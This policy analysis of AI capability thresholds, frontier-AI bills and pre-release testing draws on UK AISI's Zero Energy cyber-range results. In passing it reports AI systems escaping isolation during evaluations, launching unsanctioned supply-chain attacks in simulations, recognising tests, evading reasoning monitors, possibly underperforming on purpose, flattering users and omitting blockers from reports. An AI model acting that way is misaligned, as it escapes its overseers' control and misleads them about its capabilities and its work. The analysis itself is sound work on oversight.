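The trigger level is often the most arbitrary part of a capability threshold. A gang needs only one attempt to work, so a trigger set at success in half of all attempts is less cautious than it sounds. If a model succeeds 10 per cent of the time, a gang that makes 20 independent attempts has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. Where attempts are easy to repeat and failure has few consequences, the trigger level should be far below 50 per cent.

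Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But the Forum says capability thresholds are hard to set and evaluate, partly because the abilities that help attackers also help defenders.

### Who writes the threshold

California's SB 53 lets large frontier developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it defines and assesses those thresholds. New York and Illinois have adopted largely the same rules. A company that ignores its own framework breaks the law, but it could set a threshold that no model will reach for years. As ARI points out, these laws don't guarantee that a framework meets any standard of adequacy.

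The FRONTIER Act would add minimum standards. A large developer's framework would have to explain, among other things, how the company:

- sets thresholds and tests each model against them
- uses outsiders to check the results and the safeguards
- decides whether to release a model or use it internally
- secures the weights and responds to critical safety incidents

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue minimum requirements, leaving developers about six months to adapt before their first frameworks are due. The Under Secretary would then review the requirements at least once a year.

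How much this adds to the state laws depends on what "minimum requirements" means. The bill mostly asks for "information relating to how" a developer does things. An official might require only that every framework include a chapter on cyberattacks, or could go further and forbid any cyber threshold above a specified test result. The text seems to allow such a limit, but a developer would probably challenge it in court. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

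ARI's proposal is more explicit. The regulator would set binding standards in five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, offensive cyber capability, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, including loss of control. For each area, the developer would have to explain its tests and why they suffice, and define its thresholds in terms of model behaviour or evaluation results. It would also have to state at what point it would notify federal authorities and under what conditions it would stop development or deployment.

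Under this proposal, the regulator could raise the minimum requirements at each review but never lower them. This would keep standards from gradually weakening, but some early requirements will surely turn out to be useless. ARI would therefore let the regulator relax a technical requirement as long as the public's margin of safety doesn't shrink. But checking this requires estimating risk, which capability thresholds were supposed to avoid. A ban on lowering requirements is easier to defend for basic obligations, such as securing the model weights, than for particular tests.

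### Banning the traits by statute

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress itself to list the dangerous abilities. They announced their bill on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says superintelligence includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a similar effort in the UK.

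The bill also covers systems short of superintelligence if they have "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. Individuals who broke the bill's prohibitions, including those who did so recklessly, would face up to 20 years in prison.

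Reason objects that this would outlaw systems already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which described today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Sanders and Casar could reply that they mean to reach current systems, since they also want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. But a pause on development would leave existing products on the market, while a ban on possession would remove them. The objection therefore stands unless the sponsors want those products withdrawn, in which case they should say so plainly.

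Some people who favour strict regulation also reject the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" limited to AI that builds better AI. The narrower bill would still have to define that ability, and the current bill doesn't define "recursive self-improvement".

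### The cyber threshold and the Zero Energy test

Tests for cyberattack capability come closer to the real harm than tests in any other area, so they show how well a threshold can work at best. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing frontier models, published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

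The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research domains, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that monitors each machine for attacks, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Unlike earlier ranges, which contained a weak path for the model to find, Zero Energy had none that its builders knew of.

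Each model began on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no login details. It received only the goal of recovering the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows networks an attacker can often use it in place of the password. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

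| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Although there were only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all of them if its true success rate on this network were below about 78 per cent.

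The bigger doubts are about how closely the network resembles a real one. It was small, with no cloud services, no real users and nobody watching for intruders, and its software lacked the latest security patches. UK AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's setup let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, as the designers had meant them to do. On the other hand, Zorz notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results.

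### Does the result justify a "Critical" rating?

OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its highest level for cyber capability, if the model can do either of two things without human help. It must find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a broad goal. OpenAI at first said that it could not rule out this level for Astra. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by 2 September OpenAI had concluded that the model met it. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at launch in November, and UK AISI considers its results to support the rating for both models.

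That seems right for novel attacks, which is close to what Zero Energy measures. The test is much weaker evidence about unknown flaws in many real systems, because it involved a single simulated network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides some of the missing evidence by testing on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. Either route is enough for a "Critical" rating, so the rating doesn't depend on the Elite challenges.

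Whether either model meets OpenAI's definition depends on what "hardened" means. A bank's network has staff who investigate alarms, and Zero Energy had none. If a hardened target must have active defenders, UK AISI hasn't shown that either model meets the definition. If good configuration is enough, the result is strong evidence despite the router mistake. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify which is required, and a regulator would have to decide before a company had a new model waiting for release.

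UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. This is the correct procedure for a capability threshold, so it is not a reason to discount the result. How well the safeguards hold up in public use is a separate question that matters for the risk threshold.

### What the laws would have required

If GPT-6.2 Astra took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, it counts as a frontier model under SB 53, and OpenAI would have to follow whatever its own framework prescribes for a Critical model. That rating evidently doesn't rule out release, since OpenAI launched the model with it. California can check whether OpenAI followed its framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. If OpenAI had defined "Critical" as success against a network with live defenders, the Zero Energy result might not have triggered anything.

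The FRONTIER Act would require OpenAI to publish its risk assessments and their results by the day of release. OpenAI would almost certainly count as a very large developer, so it would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private assessor, to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. UK AISI published its findings about two weeks after the launch. The bill's transparency provisions don't require a new public report when outside evidence emerges about an unchanged model. The IVO would presumably consider the evidence in its next assessment, which might be six months away.

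Under ARI's proposal, OpenAI would have named in advance which result counts, when it would notify the government and under what conditions it would stop. ARI also suggests that a developer should halt further development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. This rule needs a deadline for the regulator's answer, because otherwise the regulator could hold up a release merely by raising a doubt, which would give it a great deal of leverage.

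The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make the model illegal regardless of its safeguards. It would probably make GPT-5.6 Sol illegal too, even though that model failed every run, because the sponsors already believe current models can hack past restrictions. A test that distinguishes the two models would therefore make little difference under such a law.

### When benefits outweigh the risk of catastrophe

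For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act also contains a risk threshold. The IVO must assess whether the company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of each. In symbols, mitigation suffices when

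Σ (probability × value of each benefit) > Σ (probability × harm of each catastrophe, with safeguards in place)

Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits, and the only catastrophe it might cause would kill a million people. US regulators often value the prevention of one death at around $13 million, so the harm comes to $13 trillion. The model passes if the probability of the catastrophe is below

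$20 billion ÷ $13 trillion ≈ 0.15 per cent

or about 1 in 650. If the benefits were $200 billion, the acceptable probability would rise to about 1 in 65. The more useful the model, the more danger the standard tolerates, and there is no upper limit. Read literally, a model with $20 billion in benefits would pass even if it were certain to cause a $1 billion disaster. The sponsors can hardly have intended that.

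The standard can also excuse a developer from cheap precautions. If the remaining risk in the $20 billion example has an expected cost of $5 billion, the model already passes. The developer wouldn't have to adopt a further $100 million safeguard, even if it would cut that expected cost to $1 billion. This is because the bill compares the whole model with all of its catastrophic risk, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit test would compare the cost of the safeguard with the harm it prevents.

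An assessor would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be and how much the safeguards reduce the danger. The benefits of a general-purpose model are hardly easier to forecast, and the developer, which has the best data on them, has a strong incentive to be optimistic. The assessor would also need to know what to compare the model with, which is unclear. If GPT-6 Astra already provides most of the benefits of GPT-6.2 Astra, arguably only the improvement should count as a benefit of the newer model. The bill partly addresses this for risks, because information can still count toward catastrophic risk even if another foundation model also provides it, but it has no matching rule for benefits.

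Critics of cost-benefit tests think these gaps make the tests unusable for events with no precedent. Two honest experts might differ a hundredfold on the chance that a model escapes control, and the result would then depend on whose estimate was used. The critics also object that customers and shareholders get most of the benefits while bystanders bear much of the risk, and that no amount of convenience could compensate for human extinction.

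Supporters of weighing a model's benefits against its risks reply that any rule permitting release accepts some risk, so regulators should make the trade-off openly. Their best example is cybersecurity, because a model that can break into a network can also show the network's owner how to secure it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that those defending networks have an advantage that may be temporary. A regulator that considered only the danger might delay a model that would have prevented more attacks than it enabled.

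Much of this disagreement is about which risks the test should cover. Weighing benefits is reasonable for cyberattacks, where the harm is usually bounded and data on past attacks exist, but much less convincing for loss of control. British regulators of hazardous industries normally treat risks above a ceiling as unacceptable and require smaller risks to be reduced as far as reasonably practicable. The FRONTIER Act could do the same by capping the probability of mass casualties and requiring worthwhile safeguards below the cap. Estimates of that probability would still be poor, but a developer could no longer offset a high estimate by forecasting large sales.

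### Dangers without an agreed test

Nobody has an equivalent of Zero Energy for loss of control, partly because the danger depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. UK AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software or services that the real target relies on. The increase is worrying, but no one knows what rate in simulations would mean an unacceptable danger in the real world.

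Automated AI research is similarly hard to define. Reason cites an estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI's use in research accounted for most of the acceleration. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

A law can impose duties before anyone has agreed on a capability threshold, so legislators don't have to wait for better science. ARI proposes that developers file confidential quarterly reports on automated research, which would give the regulator the data to set a threshold later. Waiting also doesn't guarantee that companies will be free to release their models. ARI says the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria. Even a rough published threshold would be fairer to developers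 than unspecified ones.

Thresholds also have to apply before release. OpenAI disclosed that the models that compromised Hugging Face's systems did so during its internal cyber evaluations. The company had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities, and they got past the controls meant to isolate them. A duty that began at public release would have come too late. The FRONTIER Act's frameworks must cover decisions about internal use, and ARI treats internal use as deployment, but an evaluation may take place before any decision to use or deploy the model. A law should require strong containment before a dangerous-capability test begins, based on what the developer's previous model could do.

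### Moving thresholds and ageing lists

Companies can revise their own frameworks, and some have. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days after making it. A company could therefore raise its cyber threshold, release a model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later. SB 53 has a similar 30-day rule. Developers argue, fairly, that early thresholds were often crude and that a ban on revision would preserve the mistakes. Requiring 30 days' notice before any change that weakens a threshold would still let them correct errors, and a minimum set by the regulator would limit how far they could weaken it.

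By contrast, Congress may not revisit thresholds in statute for years. UK AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute's estimate of how quickly this length doubles went from every eight months in November 2025 to every 4.7 months by February 2026. Over two years, the length would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one.

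UK AISI's own tests have become outdated just as quickly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a weakly defended range, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. Seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a newer, harder range, in all 12 attempts. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected the new range "to hold for a lot longer".

There is good reason to list the areas of danger in the statute, as ARI proposes. A broad description stays relevant longer than a test score, and a regulator under pressure can't delete it from an Act of Congress. The ability to break into a defended network, for example, will still be dangerous in ten years. The trigger levels, however, should be easier to change. The EU Code of Practice takes a useful precaution here by requiring developers that follow it to define at least one risk tier their model hasn't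 yet reached, so they can't run out of thresholds. By contrast, OpenAI's cyber scale has nothing above "Critical", which its newest models have already reached.

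## Testing before release

A capability threshold has no effect until someone tests the model against it. Pre-deployment evaluations do this before the public can use the model and, in stricter versions, before the developer's own staff rely on it. Two tests of the same model can produce very different results, depending on what the developer gives the testers and how long they have. A law that only requires "testing" therefore leaves most of the important decisions to the companies.

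### What the testers receive

The testers start with a snapshot of the model from near the end of training, ideally in two versions. One has the safeguards planned for release. The other answers requests that the public version would refuse, which shows what the model could do for someone who stole the weights or got past the safeguards. In the US, the testing body is CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

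Testers also need the developer's own results, a description of the safeguards, and the standing instructions the model receives in each product. The model's written reasoning is especially useful because without it, a tester can see that the model failed a task but not whether it lacked the skill, ran into a broken tool or gave up on purpose.

A developer can let testers use the model remotely on the developer's servers, or it can copy the weights onto the testers' machines. Remote access is simpler and protects the weights, but the developer may be able to see every question, and testers can't send classified questions to a commercial server. Testers who hold the weights can also retrain the model to find out how quickly its safeguards can be removed, but each additional copy of the weights could be stolen.

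### What they run

Capability tests range from exam questions to long tasks, such as attacking UK AISI's Zero Energy network. Much of the work is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance by giving it suitable tools, clear instructions, enough time and repeated attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If UK AISI had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded no successes, and the model would have looked no better than its predecessor.

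For biology, testers would ideally also run human studies to measure how much the model helps a person. Half the volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model and half with only the internet. Suppose 9 of 20 succeed with the model and 4 of 20 without it. The difference is 25 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −3 to +53, so the model might make no difference or might more than triple the success rate. Halving the width of that interval takes about four times as many volunteers, which is hard to arrange in the few weeks before a launch.

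Red-teamers, who play the part of attackers, then try to defeat the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. They can show that a safeguard fails but not that nobody will ever beat it, partly because users can spend far more time trying. Ten red-teamers working full time for six weeks put in 2,400 hours, while a million users spending one minute each put in almost 17,000.

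Other tests measure what the model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Testers might give it a goal and a shortcut it isn't supposed to use, such as a password, and count how often it uses it. These tests provide most of the evidence on loss of control, and they are the easiest to distort.

### What comes out

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card that reports the model's capabilities, limits and test results. Government testers normally give the developer a more detailed confidential report, because publishing a full account of how to jailbreak a model would help attackers. The developer then decides whether to release the model, fix it first or restrict who can use it.

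Developers often release a slightly different version of a model from the one that was tested, because they keep training it and adjusting its safeguards until shortly before launch, partly to fix problems the tests found. Someone therefore has to repeat the relevant tests on the final version. Otherwise, the system card describes a version that was not released.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

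CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners. Its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is a substantial record, but the programme is voluntary, so a company that dislikes the results or is in a hurry can decline to submit its next model.

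President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second voluntary route. It told security agencies to build a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and their developers can give the government up to 30 days of access. The order rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance. Its benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen would not be covered.

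An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) describes the order's 30 days as access before public release. Under the order's wording, however, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, so the public may have to wait longer.

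The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but didn't publish it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that both the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models are classified. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged the president to release the framework. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them, but that reasoning doesn't apply to the testing procedure. Without it, companies that didn't see the draft can't know what the government will require of them, and outsiders can't judge whether the government treats competitors alike.

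The White House's September accord with six companies is also voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

### Testing by the developer

California's SB 53 leaves testing to developers but requires large ones to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must publish it before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law sets no minimum for how long the tests last or how hard the testers try, so a developer can run weak tests, find nothing and publish a reassuring summary.

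The European Union asks for more. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. Developers that sign the more detailed Code of Practice also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified. They agree to report the results to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself if the developer's information isn't good enough.

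A "state of the art" standard changes as the science does, whereas a fixed list of tests would be out of date within months. But the standard also lets a developer argue that nobody knows how to test for loss of control better than the developer already does, and for now that would often be true.

### OpenAI's mandatory test with a deadline

In early June 2026, OpenAI proposed that CAISI should evaluate the most capable models before release, whether or not the developer agrees. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI had not finished by a deadline. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, points out that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

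Testing is useful even if the agency can't block a release. The government would learn what a model can do before its release, could warn hospitals and power companies, and would have a record if the developer released the model against the government's advice. The deadline also serves a legitimate purpose, because without one the agency could effectively block a model by delaying it indefinitely.

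But the deadline gives developers a reason to delay. If the testing period starts when a company announces its model, time spent negotiating over access leaves less time for testing. The US Food and Drug Administration deals with a similar problem by first checking whether an application is complete, and it can refuse to review one that isn't. Congress could start the testing period when CAISI confirms that it has the access it needs, and pause it while a developer leaves a reasonable request unanswered.

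Khan also objects that the plan never defines the "severe risk" developers must test for, and that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. Some cooperation is unavoidable, because the companies know the most about their models. But CAISI should make the final choice of tests and keep some of them secret so that developers can't prepare for them.

### The Senate bills

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would go further. Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later they were still pressing for a vote, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI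 before its autumn recess. Hawley's calls for AI regulation also put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But the idea has some support elsewhere in the party. The U.S. Senate text of a broader draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) contains an evaluation programme and a duty to participate, under headings almost identical to the Act's.

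Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy would run the tests. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, including code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day. The department would test with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and give the developer a formal report. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

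The bill has strong provisions on access but is vague about almost everything else. It doesn't specify how long a test should last, what result is acceptable, or even whether the test must be finished before release. A developer could argue that it had "participated" once it delivered the weights, while the department could argue that participation lasts until the report is ready, which might take a year. A court would probably have to decide.

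The bill's definition of loss of control is also far too broad, because it includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that writes 120 words when the user asked for 100 meets that definition, so the department could count millions of trivial events alongside the few that matter. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less. The department could propose a new definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to enact a resolution approving it.

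Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a different agency and a fixed period. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would give an NSA centre access to a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. It defines a frontier model by its performance on dangerous tasks, which avoids the problem with defining one by compute. The developer would not have to follow the NSA's advice. The bill's most original part is a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure could try out an unreleased model against their own systems. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reports that a Republican objection had blocked the bill by 1 October.

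| Design | Who tests | Duty | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | Federal agencies (cyber only) | Voluntary | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI | Voluntary | No period set in law |
| SB 53 | Developer | Must publish a summary | None set |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer, often with outside evaluators | Mandatory | None set in the Act |
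| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Mandatory | Ends at a deadline |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Mandatory | None set |
| Warner's bill | NSA | Mandatory access | At least 21 days |

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) adds a licensed verifier for the largest developers, but it defines the verifier's assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance and similar arrangements, which is different from testing its models.

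### What testing has caught

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos is the clearest case of an evaluation changing a release.

Government testers have found flaws that developers missed. OpenAI's September 2025 account of its work with CAISI describes two in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken over the session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product, but it red-teamed the released system. The testing should have come earlier, because customers were already using the product.

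Developers' own tests also find smaller problems. OpenAI's "Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol" (November 2026) reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in the company's coding product substantially reduced these omissions.

### What testing misses

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said afterwards that its standard tests had shown good results. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update. The harm was modest compared with the harms frontier laws address, but the case is relevant to those laws because testers mostly find the problems they have thought to look for.

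Testing before release can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions. A test of 1,000 sessions has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. If the public then starts ten million sessions a day, the behaviour will occur about 1,000 times a day. No realistic test before release can rule out such a problem, which is a reason to keep monitoring a model after release, even if it tested well.

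Models are also getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra recorded more signs that the model knew it was under evaluation, and in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card", November 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, had concluded in February that reliable testing before release was becoming harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

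The effect on a result can be large. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 2 per cent of real tasks but only 0.1 per cent of tasks that it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 90 per cent of the tests. The measured rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

which is about a seventh of the true rate. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, replay real tasks with the users' details removed, or compare the test results with what happens after release. A model might also underperform on purpose in a capability test. In that case the score shows only the least the model can do. A success such as Zero Energy is therefore much more trustworthy than a failure, whatever the model suspected.

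Lack of time makes these problems worse. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, while earlier testers had been given months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That is plausible for question sets, which a computer can mark overnight, but much less plausible for red-teaming or a trial with volunteers.

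### Access and time in a statute

None of the designs in the table guarantees both deep access and enough time. A statute should at least entitle testers to a version of the model without safeguards, the model's reasoning and the developer's earlier results. Many tests work without the weights, so testers should get them only when a test needs them. Warner's bill would send every frontier model's weights to the NSA, which would put the most valuable files of several competing companies in one place. The agency is presumably good at guarding secrets, but holding the weights would make it a very attractive target.

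A minimum testing time is harder to write into law, because a small update needs days and a much stronger model may need months. Anthropic proposes that an agency could treat it as a violation if the independent evaluator lacked the time or access for a "high-integrity evaluation". This standard adapts to the model, but it relies on evaluators to complain about a company that may be paying them. A fixed minimum, which the regulator could shorten for minor updates, would give evaluators a specific rule to cite. The system card should also state how long each outside tester had, which versions they received and which of their requests the developer refused. This would take the developer little work and would expose most cases where testers had too little time or access.

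### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, often to write code and run experiments with wide access to the company's systems. If the model sabotages that work or a spy steals the model, the harm doesn't depend on whether it has been released. The Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI during an evaluation.

Most of the testing rules start too late to help. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", and Warner's 21-day period is counted back from the date a model enters commerce. But the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's duty to participate applies to anyone who takes steps to begin a covered training run, so the Department of Energy could ask for an internal model even though the deployment ban wouldn't apply to it.

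California requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Anthropic proposes public risk reports every six months, which would include the riskier internal models. The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests that a model used only for internal processes can fall outside the rules if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This exception is uncomfortable because it might cover a model that did nothing but research on its own successor.

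Developers rightly object that they produce too many snapshots during training to stop for a six-week test of each one, but a law doesn't have to treat every snapshot as a deployment. It could require a short automated test before a model gets broad access to the company's code or can act without approval, and a full test if the short one shows a clear jump in dangerous ability. Periodic reports are a useful supplement, but by themselves they may arrive months after the company starts using the model.

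### Changes after the first test

Further training, new tools, more computation for reasoning or weaker safeguards can make a released model more dangerous. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model, but leaves the developer to judge which changes are substantial.

Anthropic is more specific. A developer would publish a system card when it puts a covered model on general release and the model is either materially more capable, in a listed area of risk, than anything it has deployed before, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The second condition is valuable, because a company can increase the danger without touching the weights. The first has a loophole. If a developer makes ten updates and each improves a dangerous skill by 5 per cent, no single step may look material, but the total improvement is

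1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63 per cent

Comparing each update with the last fully tested model would close the loophole. The words "general release" leave another gap, because a developer could give a model to a hundred selected companies, much as Anthropic itself did with Mythos, without having to publish a system card. The six-monthly risk report would eventually cover the model.

### What the developer may black out

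Some redactions are necessary, since a system card shouldn't explain how to get a pathogen recipe out of a model. But Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint would let a company withhold material to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, which could cover almost anything. Khan also notes that an annual audit of whether the company follows its own framework wouldn't check the redactions.

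SB 53 makes developers describe and justify each redaction, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic adds a useful standard that a reader of the public risk report should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who has seen everything. The independent evaluator would read the unredacted version and comment publicly on whether the redactions were appropriate. This would catch a company that removed an alarming result and left in the reassuring ones. A statute should also require the developer to file the full version with the regulator, and should let the regulator overrule redactions, because otherwise an evaluator's complaint would have no effect.

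### Staff and delay

The number of testers that a mandatory scheme needs is smaller than one might expect. Take five developers, roughly the number that Khan counts at the frontier, with four covered releases a year each and six weeks per test:

5 × 4 × 6 = 120 team-weeks a year

If each team works 44 weeks a year, the government would need about three full-time teams at a minimum. If cyberattacks, biology and loss of control each need six weeks per model from a separate group of specialists, the total is 360 team-weeks, or just over eight teams. Companies also like to answer a rival's launch with their own, so releases bunch together, and three teams can't test four models at once. CAISI's 40 evaluations since 2024 suggest that the number of tests is manageable, though many were probably less thorough than these would be.

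Six weeks is also longer than several of the proposals allow. A 42-day test would fit within the draft executive order's 90 days, but not within the final order's 30 days or the 21 days that Warner's bill guarantees. OpenAI's plan sets a 30-day deadline, so every developer could release its model before the test finished, however many people CAISI hired.

Delay has real costs, and the earlier example of a model with $20 billion in benefits gives an idea of their size. If those benefits arrive over a year, a six-week delay costs about $2.3 billion. Against a catastrophe that would kill a million people, valued at $13 trillion, the delay is worthwhile if testing lowers the probability by

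$2.3 billion ÷ $13 trillion ≈ 0.018 per cent

or about 1 in 5,600. Against a cyberattack that would do $1 billion of damage, no reduction in probability could justify it. On these figures, long tests make sense for models that might contribute to mass casualties and are hard to defend for anything less.

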